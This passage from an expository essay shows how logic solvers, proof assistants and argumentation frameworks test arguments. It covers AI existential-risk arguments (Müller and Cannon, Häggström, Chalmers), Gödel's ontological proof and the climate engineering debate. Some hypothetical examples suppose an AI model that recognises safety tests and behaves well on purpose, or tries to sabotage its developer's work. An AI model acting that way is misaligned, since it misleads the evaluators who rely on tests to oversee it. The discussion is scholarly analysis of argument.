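| One word in two senses | This chatbot is aligned, since it follows instructions. Aligned AI wants what is best for humanity. So this chatbot wants what is best for humanity. | Only if the translation has a symbol for each sense |
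| Contradictory premises | A superintelligent AI will understand everything that people understand. It won't understand that people want to live. So it will kill us. | No, but a consistency check does |
| Circularity | AI is bound to take over, because an AI takeover is inevitable. | No |
| False premise | Computers do only what their programmers intend. No programmer intends a takeover. So no computer will take over. | No |
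| Weak evidence | The last three models passed their safety tests, so the next one will be safe. | Yes, but it rejects strong evidence too |
| Omitted alternative | Either we ban advanced AI or it destroys us. We won't ban it. So it will destroy us. | No |

### Errors that leave a countermodel

If x stands for AI systems and y for safeguards, the example of swapped quantifiers becomes:

∀y ∃x Defeats(x, y), therefore ∃x ∀y Defeats(x, y)

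The premise that every safeguard is defeated by some AI system does not imply that some AI system defeats every safeguard. A solver can show this with two AI systems and two safeguards, where each system defeats only one safeguard, and a different one. But if the translator accidentally writes the premise's quantifiers in the same order as the conclusion's, the two formulas are identical and the argument is valid. Xu and colleagues therefore include quantifier order in their checklist for judging translations.

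The same checklist covers formulas that state as actual what the sentence states only as possible. First-order logic has no symbol for "possibly" or "probably". A translator who leaves both words out of the example about escape gets the same formula twice, so the formalization no longer contains the error. *Logical Fallacy Detection* (Jin, Lalwani and colleagues, 2022) has a similar example in its collection of fallacies: special effects make it possible to fake a moon landing, therefore the moon landing was a fake.

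If an argument is missing a premise, the solver might find a countermodel, such as a world where AI systems are smarter than people but leave them in charge. But it would also find a countermodel to most good arguments in ordinary prose, because they leave premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a program to reconstruct the arguments in more than 3,000 texts, mostly about matters of public debate. About 41% of the premises were unstated in the original texts, according to a count made with a language model. A countermodel may therefore show only that the reconstruction is unfinished.

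Ryu and colleagues' program revises each reconstruction until the solver accepts it. Since any argument can be made valid by adding a premise, a program that only did this would never report that an argument is invalid. They therefore have a language model look for fallacies first. If it finds a formal fallacy, which is an error in logical form, the program skips the validity check, so the solver plays no part in catching the error.

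A validity check can't distinguish weak inductive evidence from strong, because no number of passed safety tests guarantees that the next model will be safe. A solver will reject an argument from three million tests as well as one from three. An earlier program from the same team had to make every argument deductively valid, and it distorted about 81% of the inductive ones. The newer program adds the premise that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. Every inductive argument then passes, so a person still has to judge whether three tests are enough.

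### Errors that a valid argument can contain

No situation makes contradictory premises true, so no countermodel exists and every conclusion follows. Once we spell out that there will be a superintelligent AI and that people understand that they want to live, the premises in the table prove both that the AI will kill us and that it will save us. To find the contradiction, we have to have the solver check separately whether the premises can all be true together. A program found such a contradiction in the axioms of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. In the AI example, the usual repair is to say that the AI will understand what people want but not care.

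A circular argument is valid because its premise and conclusion are the same claim, so one can't be true while the other is false. A program can detect the simplest cases by comparing the formulas for the premise and conclusion. The argument reconstruction program in *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) sends an argument back for revision if its proof is circular. It is harder to detect a premise that differs from the conclusion but that only people who already accept the conclusion would believe.

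A solver also takes every premise as given, even if it is false. A premise can be false because it omits an alternative. For example, "either we ban advanced AI or it destroys us" is false if we could build it safely. Listing the premises can still help people find the false ones. For *ReviewScore*, fifteen graduate students examined reviews of 40 papers submitted to an AI conference. They judged that 15.2% of the alleged weaknesses were incorrect or rested on a false premise, which was sometimes unstated. Language models' ratings agreed only moderately with the students', but agreement was significantly higher when the models rated each premise separately than when they rated the whole criticism at once.

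### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. (The singularity claim)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (The orthogonality thesis)
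3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

According to Müller and Cannon, "superintelligence" in the first premise means much more of the general intelligence that people have, while "intelligence" in the second means only the ability to find ways to reach a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence.

Suppose a translator doesn't notice this and uses one predicate, Super, for both. Let x range over the AI systems that people could realistically build. AnyGoal(x) means that x's intelligence is compatible with any goal, including goals that would lead to human extinction.

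1. ∃x (Super(x) ∧ Uncontrolled(x))
2. ∀x (Super(x) → AnyGoal(x))
3. ∀x ((Uncontrolled(x) ∧ AnyGoal(x)) → Risk(x))

The conclusion is ∃x (Super(x) ∧ Risk(x)). We have to add the third premise because risk does not appear in either of the original two. The argument is now valid. The first premise implies that there is a superintelligent system that nobody controls, the second that it could have any goal, and the third that it poses a risk.

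The first formula is weaker than the English version, in which every superintelligent AI would be out of control. When the authors presented the paper in an online forum, a reader objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* be out of control. The authors replied that they had meant it definitely would be, but that the argument might not need that claim. The proof shows that the argument needs only one uncontrolled system.

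A translator who follows Müller and Cannon would use two predicates, General and Instrumental:

1. ∃x (General(x) ∧ Uncontrolled(x))
2. ∀x (Instrumental(x) → AnyGoal(x))
3. ∀x ((Uncontrolled(x) ∧ AnyGoal(x)) → Risk(x))

The conclusion is now ∃x (General(x) ∧ Risk(x)), and it no longer follows. Here is a countermodel with a single system, *a*:

| | General | Uncontrolled | Instrumental | AnyGoal | Risk |
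|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | true | true | false | false | false |

The first premise is true of *a*. The other two are true because *a* does not meet their conditions. We can think of *a* as an uncontrolled AI that surpasses people at everything but reflects on its goals and rejects any that would harm us.

A bridging premise makes the argument valid again:

∀x (General(x) → Instrumental(x))

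It seems obvious that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because a system that is better than people at almost everything should also be better at finding ways to reach its goals. Müller and Cannon anticipate this point and reply that even if it is true, the orthogonality thesis holds only for the instrumental part.

In the formal version, their reply depends on the meaning of Instrumental, a new predicate that is as ambiguous as the old one. If it means "has at least instrumental intelligence", the bridging premise is plausible. But the second premise then also covers systems that can reflect on their goals, and Müller and Cannon deny that such systems could have any goal. If it means "has only instrumental intelligence", they can accept the second premise, but the bridging premise is false by definition.

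### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon consider whether either sense of "intelligence" would work for both premises. If it means general intelligence in both, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as pointless, and a more intelligent system should be able to do the same.

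Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. A program that plays Go better than anyone is no threat to humanity, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise things about the world outside the game, such as that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can work this out would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

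Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would have to judge both goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips, so it should nearly always keep its goal. It might change its goal if a more powerful AI promised it enough paperclips for doing so, but it would still be acting to increase the number of paperclips.

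Häggström also points out that the word "accessible" is ambiguous in Müller and Cannon's own argument. They say that some thoughts, such as that killing all humans is bad, would not be accessible to a superintelligent Go player. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go player could consider the thought that killing all humans is bad, but it would conclude that the thought is false if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go".

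Forum critics made much the same objection. The authors answered that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis implies that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A critic replied that an agent can consider anything without being moved by it. The critic's reading of the thesis is much easier to defend, and it is enough for the existential risk argument.

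Häggström accepts that the argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any agent that learned them would act on them. Häggström doubts this combination but admits that the defence of the paperclip maximiser has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. A program that compares formulas would not detect this circularity, since the assumption and the conclusion are different claims.

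The argument may also omit an alternative. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that a self-revising AI might end up with one of a few goals. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could end up with almost any goal, and the three moral assumptions suggest that it would always end up with the same one. If only a few final goals are possible, alignment researchers could try to start an AI with a goal that leads to a good one.

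Häggström counts any probability above zero as an "existential risk", so the conclusion stands unless we are certain that all three moral assumptions are true. He estimates the risk over the next hundred years at around 10%, but the two premises don't support any particular figure. According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI *could* have a dangerous goal, which doesn't imply that it probably will.

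### One symbol or two

In the forum discussion, the authors gave a more formal version of the argument. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is both out of human control and able to have any goals, then there is an existential risk. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect. This argument is valid, but the authors now object to the second premise because they doubt that one system could have both features.

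Müller and Cannon's objection has hardly changed since their paper, but it is now about the truth of a premise instead of the validity of the argument. The solver's verdict depends on whether the translator used one symbol or two, so it doesn't show whether they are right. The formulas do clarify the disagreement, which is over whether an AI capable enough to escape human control would also tend to give up goals that harm people.

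A program could help by trying several translations and reporting where they differ. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) describes a method that picks, from a pool of candidate formulas, the weakest ones that imply the sentence and the strongest ones that the sentence implies. The gap between them is the remaining ambiguity, and it suggests questions to ask the author, such as whether the orthogonality thesis covers systems that can reflect on their goals. Adding candidates or background facts can reduce the measured ambiguity but never increase it, though the facts must be written in formal language for the solver. The method can compare only the formulas in the pool, so it will miss the second meaning if nobody has thought of it.

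### Detecting fallacies by translation into logic

Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, tested whether a solver could detect fallacies in short texts. In one of their examples, the speaker has met a single tall man who loved cheese and concludes that every tall person likes it. Their program, NL2FOL, works in four steps:

1. A language model separates the claim (a tall man loved cheese) from what the speaker infers (all tall people like cheese).
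2. It picks out the people, things and properties involved, and adds background knowledge, such as that people who love cheese like it.
3. It combines all this into a formula.
4. A solver looks for a countermodel, and a language model explains the result in English.

Here the countermodel contains John, who is tall and likes cheese, and Jane, who is tall but need not like it.

Lalwani and colleagues compared NL2FOL using GPT-4o with GPT-4o answering directly. The table gives their F1 scores for spotting fallacies.

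| Source of the fallacies | NL2FOL | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly quiz websites | 78% | 96% |
| News articles about climate change | 80% | 58% |

The quiz questions were public, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. It missed more than half of the fallacies in the climate articles when it answered directly.

Most of NL2FOL's success depends on adding background knowledge. Without that step, its accuracy was 54% on the quiz examples and 57% on the climate examples, where guessing would get 50%. Problems with background knowledge caused 54 of the 100 errors that the researchers examined. For instance, the program classified the inference from "two dogs are fighting in a field" to "the dogs are outside" as a fallacy because it lacked the premise that fields are outside. An unjustified background premise can cause the opposite error, making a fallacious argument pass as valid.

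The test was also easier than checking real arguments. Lalwani and colleagues made its valid examples by joining pairs of sentences about everyday scenes, such as a boy jumping on a skateboard and a boy doing a skateboarding trick. NL2FOL therefore had to distinguish fallacies about climate change from these everyday examples, and its scores don't measure how often it would reject a good argument about climate change or AI.

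Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForEx*, asked 15 models to name the fallacies in sentences about climate change and explain their answers, then translated the explanations into Lean, a proof assistant. For 14 of the models, Lean accepted more than 90% of the explanations, but only about 20% of the answers matched the human labels. Lean accepts so many because each explanation supplies its own rule, such as that a broad conclusion from vague evidence is a faulty generalisation. Lean checks that the label follows from the rule, but it cannot check whether the evidence is vague.

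### How often the errors occur

Jin and colleagues had annotators go through news articles about climate change sentence by sentence and label the fallacies. These are the types closest to the errors discussed here:

| Type | Share of labelled fallacies |
|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 10.2% |
| Deductive fallacy | 6.5% |
| False dilemma | 3.8% |
| Equivocation (one word in two senses) | 1.9% |
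| Circular claim | 0.5% |

The figures are shares of the fallacies found, so they do not measure how many arguments contain one. They probably also understate equivocation. Müller and Cannon had to compare definitions from different parts of the literature to make their case, and an annotator reading one sentence at a time would miss that kind of shift in meaning.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. Annotators labelled one sentence a fallacy, though its only content is that a man called Barrie now works for a climate institute in Canberra. Huang and colleagues tested 15 models on it, and 14 classified it as not a fallacy. In another example, the argument is that there are no carbon emissions because carbon is a solid. Twelve models classified this as equivocation, presumably because "carbon emissions" usually means carbon dioxide, but the human label was a general "fallacy of logic".

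Language models could count fallacies in many more texts, but they often mistake one type for another. Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026), in *Beyond Logical Forms*, gave six models short examples of fallacies and a list of 13 types. The models chose the right type 56% to 63% of the time. When the prompt also described patterns typical of each type, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63% to 73%.

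Fallacy detectors can also mistake good arguments for bad ones. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, had a model write sound arguments that follow the same patterns as fallacies. For example, citing a climatologist about the climate is reasonable, but it follows the same pattern as citing a talk-show host, which is a fallacious appeal to authority. A classifier trained on a standard benchmark flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own valid examples as fallacious, but 58.9% of the new arguments. Human judges checked a sample of the new arguments and found nearly all of them valid.

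The language model Claude Sonnet 5 had a smaller gap, 24.1% against 37.6%. When Singh and colleagues asked it whether each argument was fallacious, without asking for a type, it flagged the new arguments less often than the benchmark's own examples. The wording of the question could therefore greatly change a count of fallacies in writing about AI risk. Many AI risk arguments cite experts or describe a chain of events leading to disaster, and a detector that relies on patterns could misclassify Carlsmith's six premises as a slippery slope.

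## What proof assistants have found in philosophical and policy arguments

Researchers have been checking philosophical arguments by computer for more than a decade, with most of the work on an argument for the existence of God. No experiment can test its conclusion, and the same is true of the arguments about AI risk. It was already in logical notation, which most AI risk arguments are not, so nobody had to extract it from prose.

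### Gödel's ontological argument

The logician Kurt Gödel sketched the argument in 1970, and Dana Scott wrote down a slightly different version in 1972. It concerns "positive" properties, a term that only the premises explain. A God-like being is one that has every positive property. Scott's premises are:

1. Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
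3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The first two premises imply that for any positive property, something could have it. If nothing could have a positive property, that property would trivially imply every property, so every property and its negation would be positive, which premise 1 rules out. Premise 3 then implies that a God-like being could exist. The rest of the proof shows that if this is possible, such a being must exist.

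First-order logic has no symbol for "necessarily", so the argument needs a richer language. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, describe the usual solution, which is to treat a statement as something that can be true in some possible worlds and false in others. "Necessarily p" is true in a world w if p is true in every world v that is possible from w:

(□p)(w) = ∀v (R(w, v) → p(v))

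A proof assistant for higher-order logic, such as Isabelle/HOL, can use this definition directly. The same method would let a translator preserve the difference between "an AI system could escape" and "an AI system escapes".

### The contradiction in Gödel's version

The automated prover Leo-II found that Gödel's 1970 premises contradict each other. *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) describes the inconsistency as previously unknown, and Kirchner and colleagues say philosophers had missed it.

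The fault is in Gödel's definition of an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily implies all of the thing's properties. A thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. Nothing could have the property of not being identical to itself, so that property trivially implies every property and counts as an essence of everything. A thing could therefore exist necessarily only if something had this impossible property, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts two other claims in the argument, that necessary existence is a positive property and that, for any positive property, something could have it.

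Scott's definition adds that a thing must have its own essence, which removes the contradiction. Researchers have also verified Scott's version in the proof assistants Isabelle/HOL and Coq. Scott made the change in 1972, so anyone who defended his version did not have to change their position when Leo-II found the fault.

Another problem with the verified argument is that its premises imply that every truth is a necessary truth, so if it is raining in Oslo today, it could not have been dry. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed this out before anyone had checked the argument by computer, and the provers later confirmed it. C. Anthony Anderson, Melvin Fitting and others changed the premises to avoid this result. Computer checks showed that Anderson's and Fitting's versions are valid, though Anderson's has the drawback of allowing more than one God-like being. Philosophers did revise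 their arguments in this case, but mainly because of an objection a person had found.

### What the 2026 work adds

Benzmüller and Scott published a larger study of Gödel's and Scott's versions in 2025, using Isabelle/HOL. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) translates the study's 30 files into Lean. A program compared 548 statements in the two systems and found every pair identical. The Lean version also proves five results that had been left unresolved. Automated provers had reported proofs of them, but Isabelle/HOL could not reconstruct those proofs at the time.

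Lean can list the assumptions that each proof uses. For the proof that Gödel's 1970 premises are inconsistent, the list includes no assumption about which worlds are possible from which, so choosing a different account of necessity within this framework would not remove the contradiction. Each list covers only one proof, and another proof of the same theorem may need fewer assumptions.

In *Proofs Without Nominals*, Benzmüller (2026) asks whether the checked proofs of Gödel's argument have counterparts in the argument's own logic. The encoding can refer to a particular possible world, which the argument's own language cannot do. A proof that relies on such a reference is correct in Isabelle/HOL but may not correspond to any proof in the original logic. Benzmüller wrote programs to detect these references and found that every statement proved in the 2025 study has a proof without them. The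 search also showed that one result does not need an extra assumption about possible worlds, contrary to what the study had reported.

The article answers three questions that the 2025 study left open, but its first proofs were unconvincing. Gödel wrote that the combination of "any number" of positive properties is positive, and the proofs applied this to a combination of zero properties. A reader who rejects that case can reject the proofs. Benzmüller therefore restricted the premise to combinations of at least two different properties and proved the results again, though one variant also needed a changed definition. A program that searches for proofs can use any case the wording permits, including cases the author probably never considered.

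### An author who revised a theory

The philosopher Edward Zalta is the clearest example of someone changing their position. His theory of abstract objects, also written in formal logic, avoided certain paradoxes by treating some expressions as ungrammatical. When Daniel Kirchner encoded the theory in Isabelle/HOL, he found that the paradoxes could return through phrases of the form "the object such that...". Zalta revised the theory, and he now accepts the expressions as grammatical but allows the paradoxical ones to refer to nothing.

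Zalta had also used the automated prover Prover9 on an older argument for God's existence, by Anselm. He and Paul Oppenheimer had reconstructed the argument with three premises, and Prover9 showed that the conclusion followed from one of them alone.

In both cases, the person who wrote the theory or reconstruction helped check it. Once the fault was found, Zalta could decide what the theory should say. Someone who finds a fault in a formal version of another person's argument cannot settle whether the fault is in the argument or the translation.

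### Spinoza and the principle of sufficient reason

Spinoza wrote the *Ethics* in prose but arranged it as definitions, axioms and proofs. Proposition V is that no two substances share an attribute. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in 1984 that Spinoza's proof shows at most that two substances do not share all their attributes. Michael Della Rocca replied in 2008 that the principle of sufficient reason, that every fact has an explanation, fills the gap. He argued that something must explain why two substances are distinct, and only a difference in attributes could explain it.

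Nakamura (2026), in *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4*, tests this reply. The study represents the principle as the premise that any two distinct substances differ in at least one attribute. A six-line proof then shows that substances with all the same attributes are identical. Proposition V does not follow, as this countermodel shows:

| | Attribute A | Attribute B |
|---|---|---|
| Substance 1 | yes | yes |
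| Substance 2 | yes | no |

The substances differ in B, so the premise is true, but they share A.

A second countermodel concerns Proposition XIV, that God is the only substance. Spinoza's proof needs the claim that God has every attribute that any substance has. Nakamura tries to derive it from the premise that every such attribute belongs to some god. This fails because there could be two gods, one of which has an attribute that the other lacks. If we add that there is at most one god, the claim follows, but that premise is itself strong.

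Bennett had already found the gap in Proposition V without a computer. The new result is that one precise version of Della Rocca's reply does not close it. Della Rocca could answer that the principle of sufficient reason is stronger than Nakamura's premise, but a stronger version that is not trivial is hard to write. For example, the premise that any two things differ in some property is trivially true, because only the first thing has the property of being identical to the first thing. Nakamura does not test stronger versions or claim to have settled the debate.

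The countermodel also satisfies fewer of Spinoza's axioms than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, it satisfies both the axioms and the added premise. But Nakamura explains in the discussion of scope that two of the axioms together would make every attribute a substance, and the model keeps attributes and substances apart. Nakamura expects that a larger model would satisfy all the axioms but has not built one.

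An earlier draft had a more serious problem of this kind. One Lean theorem was named as a proof that the full Proposition V could not be derived from the principle alone, but its statement was just "True", which Lean can prove in one step. Lean checks a theorem's statement, not its name, so the file passed. Nakamura withdrew such theorems because readers could mistake them for machine-checked results, and now relies on the countermodels. The formalization has about 2,950 lines in ten files, including documentation, so few readers are likely to check every statement against its name.

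### The climate engineering debate

The closest case to AI risk is the debate over climate engineering, which is large-scale intervention in the climate to counter climate change. Like AI risk, it involves a new technology, possible catastrophe and doubts about whether institutions can stay in control. Betz and Cacean mapped the debate in a study for Germany's research ministry. *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2020) formalizes eight of the arguments about risk from that map in Isabelle/HOL.

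In prose, argument A22 is that climate engineering is not desirable because it is morally wrong. The formal version has one symbol for each half of the sentence:

```
Premise:           CEisWrong
Unstated premise:  CEisWrong → CEisNotDesirable
Conclusion:        CEisNotDesirable
```

Without the middle line, the argument has a countermodel in which climate engineering is wrong but still desirable. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the line themselves. The model finder Nitpick then found a situation in which all three statements are true, so they are consistent, and Isabelle/HOL proved the conclusion.

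The added line is the argument's associated conditional. Adding that conditional makes any argument valid, so we learn little from the proof. But writing the line down gives readers something to dispute. Someone could think, for example, that climate engineering wrongs future generations and still prefer it to letting the planet overheat.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller learned more by checking how the arguments support or attack each other. Nitpick found a countermodel to each of the map's seven support and attack links in this group, but adding three premises made all seven valid.

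| Links | Premise added |
|---|---|
| A45 (stopping abruptly would be catastrophic) supports A22; A46 (institutions may be unable to control the technology) supports A22 | If a catastrophe is possible, climate engineering is wrong |
| A47 (climate engineering is irreversible) and A48 (irreversible interventions are wrong) jointly support A22; A49 (its side effects are unpredictable, so it is wrong) supports A22 | If every act of climate engineering is wrong, deploying it is wrong |
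| A50 (preventing climate change is also irreversible and has unforeseen side effects) attacks A48 and A49; A51 (every intervention has unpredictable side effects) attacks A49 | Preventing climate change is not wrong |

The first premise matters most. Taken literally, it rules out climate engineering no matter how unlikely the catastrophe is or how bad the alternatives are. An argument that we should not build advanced AI because it could cause a catastrophe needs a similar premise. The second premise mostly just connects two symbols that the formalizers had introduced separately. The third shows how a critic could resist the objection in A50 by accepting that preventing climate change is also wrong, though few people would want to accept that.

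Argument A46 also needed a principle of logic. Its premises are that institutions could lose control of the technology, and that if they did, a catastrophe would be possible. These imply only that a catastrophe could become possible, not that one is possible. Nitpick found a countermodel, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the principle that whatever is possibly possible is possible. Most readers would make this step without noticing it, but the principle fails for some kinds of possibility. For example, a child who cannot swim could learn to, and could then swim across a lake, but cannot swim across it now.

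The proofs depend on how closely the formulas follow the prose. In A50, the original claim is that preventing climate change is irreversible "to some extent", but the formula omits this qualification. A defender of A48 could reply that only severe irreversibility is wrong, in which case A50 would not refute it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also changed two links in Betz and Cacean's map, relying on their own judgement that the changes better fitted the wording of the arguments rather than on a result from the solver.

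Betz and Cacean had found the arguments, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated them by hand and thought of the missing premises. The software could only test the premises they proposed. The study demonstrated the method, and it does not report whether anyone involved in the debate changed their mind.

### What language models have changed about the cost

Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Scott's argument into Coq entirely by hand. For the Lean version, Benzmüller worked interactively with the language model Claude on the whole translation, including the proofs. The proofs take up 497 lines in Lean, compared with 212 in Isabelle/HOL, where automated tools fill in more of the steps. Readers do not have to trust Claude, because a program compares the statements with the originals and Lean checks the proofs.

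Language models have also sped up work on open questions. At a conference in July 2026, Benzmüller suggested that AI might help with the questions left over from the 2025 study, and proofs for some of them followed within a day. Benzmüller held these back because they seemed to depend on references to particular worlds, a concern that led to the detection programs. Björn Lindheim later used a system of Claude agents to study a draft of *Proofs Without Nominals*. Lindheim found a proof containing such a reference that the detectors missed, and Benzmüller then corrected the detectors. Lindheim also answered several of the remaining questions within days.

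Conventional automated provers could already find many proofs with little computation. In Benzmüller's tests, they together proved 227 of the 294 theorems in the collection within ten seconds each, on a single processor core. Language models save more labour by writing the formal text and finding the proofs that those provers miss.

Neither of Benzmüller's articles reports the hours or costs of the work, and both start from arguments that people had already formalized. The Lean translation was easy to check because it could be compared with an Isabelle/HOL version. A language model could now attempt the work that people did by hand for the climate debate. But a first translation from prose has no earlier formal version to check against, so someone would still have to compare each formula with the original text.

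## Representing objections and replies with defeasible argumentation

Most steps in arguments about AI risk are defeasible, unlike the steps in a checked proof. A defeasible step supports its conclusion, but a new objection can undermine that support even if every premise is still true. For example, if a model has passed every safety test, we have a reason to think it is safe, but we lose that reason if we learn that the model recognised the tests.

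In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) puts this kind of reasoning into deductive form. He argues that human-level AI will lead to superintelligence, and qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. The argument is valid, but its conclusion has the same qualification, so predicting superintelligence also requires arguing that no defeater will occur. Much of the disagreement is about whether one will.

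### Dung's framework

The standard theory of defeasible argumentation comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995). (He is not the Leonard Dung who replied to Cappelen and colleagues.) His frameworks are networks of arguments and attacks, like the earlier one for Carlsmith's fifth premise, and the content of the arguments doesn't affect the calculation of which ones are acceptable.

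Dung's example is a quarrel between two people, A and B, whose countries are at war. A blames B's government for blocking peace talks by not recognising A's government. B replies that A's government is equally to blame, since it does not recognise B's government either. A then says that B's government is terrorist, which would justify not recognising it. A's first argument and B's reply attack each other, and A's terrorism argument attacks B's reply.

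One way to decide which arguments stand is to find the grounded set:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave the other arguments undecided.

Nothing attacks the terrorism argument, so we accept it and reject the reply. The opening argument then has no attackers left, so we accept that too. In Dung's notation, a function F takes a set of arguments S and returns the arguments that S can defend:

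F(S) = {A : for every B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B}

The grounded set is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. We reach it here by starting from the empty set and applying F twice.

This method is cautious. Suppose one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and another is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so the grounded set is empty. Dung's preferred sets represent the positions that somebody could defend. A preferred set contains no attacks between its own members, attacks everything that attacks it, and cannot grow without breaking one of those two rules. The Nixon example has two preferred sets, one for each argument.

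The two methods can disagree about an argument that both sides of a dispute would accept. Suppose a developer argues that a model passed its safety test, so there is no need to delay its release. One critic says the model recognised the test and behaved well on purpose, and another says it passed only because it did not understand the task. The critics contradict each other, but either objection would defeat the developer's argument. The case for a delay is therefore in both preferred sets, while the grounded method leaves it undecided.

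### What an objection attacks

*Introducing Argumentation*, from the British defence ministry's research laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes three kinds of attack. The examples in the table are objections to the argument that the next model will be safe because the last three passed their safety tests.

| Attack | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | A premise | One of the three models failed, and its developer misreported the result. |
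| Rebutting | The conclusion | The next model has already tried to sabotage its developer's work, so it is not safe. |
| Undercutting | The inference | The next model will be far more capable, so the old tests may miss its dangerous abilities. |

Whether an objection is labeled a rebuttal or an undercut can determine whether it defeats its target. Two arguments with contradictory conclusions normally rebut each other, which produces a deadlock. An undercut normally attacks in only one direction, so it defeats its target unless someone answers it. An analyst who enters a vague objection as an undercut therefore gives it an advantage it would not have as a rebuttal.

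Argument schemes help analysts find undercuts. A scheme is a common pattern of defeasible argument together with critical questions for testing it. In one scheme, for example, people infer that a claim is true because an expert says so. Its questions include whether the expert works in the right field and whether other experts agree. The second question matters when someone quotes a leading AI researcher on existential risk, because other leading researchers disagree. A bad answer weakens the inference without showing that the quotation is inaccurate or the claim false.

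### Chalmers's amplification premise

*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* is an online exercise in mapping the debate about superintelligence. It uses the Argument Interchange Format, in which some nodes are claims and others are inferences or conflicts between claims. Because an inference has its own node, an objection can attack it directly, and the map represents Müller and Cannon's objection this way. A program can turn such a map into one of Dung's frameworks. Dstl's *Explaining presumptive arguments* (2022) describes a conversion that keeps each argument linked to its node, so users can see on the original map which parts survive.

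The map's main worked example is Chalmers's amplification premise, that once there is AI more intelligent than any human, far more intelligent AI will soon follow. The argument for it is that a more intelligent system is better at designing intelligent systems, so each generation can build a better one. The map has four objections to the premise and a reply to each.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
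| Motivation: the AI will not want to build a more intelligent successor. | One AI that greatly values building better AI is enough. |
| Diminishing returns: each gain in intelligence will lead to a smaller one. | The proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. |
| Prevention: somebody will block the work. | They are unlikely to keep this up. |
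| Resources: energy or money will run out. | There will probably be enough. |

The map's author then adds the complexity brake, an idea from a 2011 essay by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his co-author Greaves. It holds that the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Here are the results at each stage:

| Stage | What changes | Preferred sets | Amplification argument under the grounded method |
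|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The amplification argument and each of the four objections attack each other | Two | Undecided |
| 2 | Each reply attacks its objection | One | Accepted |
| 3 | The complexity brake attacks the proportionality thesis | One | Rejected |
| 4 | The proportionality thesis attacks the complexity brake | Two | Undecided |

At stage 1, one preferred set contains only the amplification argument and the other contains all four objections. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded method accepts none of them. At stage 2, nothing attacks the replies, so we accept them, reject the four objections and accept the amplification argument.

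In stage 3, the map's author reports a single outcome, in which the amplification premise fails, but the attacks described so far give a tie. Although the complexity brake defeats the proportionality thesis, which was the reply to diminishing returns, diminishing returns and the amplification argument still attack each other. The reported outcome follows if the proportionality thesis is also a premise of the amplification argument, because defeating a premise defeats any argument that relies on it. This is a fair reading, since Chalmers calls the thesis the argument's most crucial assumption. *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* recommends the same treatment in general, combining an argument with the arguments that support it.

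With that link in place, we accept the complexity brake and the other three replies at stage 3. We reject the proportionality thesis, the amplification argument, and the objections about motivation, prevention and resources. Diminishing returns now has no attackers, so we accept it.

At stage 4, the map's author imagines Chalmers answering that the complexity brake is just another argument from diminishing returns, which the proportionality thesis already defeats. With this reply added, the thesis and the brake attack each other. There are then two preferred sets, one containing the thesis and the amplification argument, and the other containing the brake and the argument from diminishing returns. Without the link added at stage 3, a third preferred set would contain both the brake and the amplification argument.

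### What the arrows leave out

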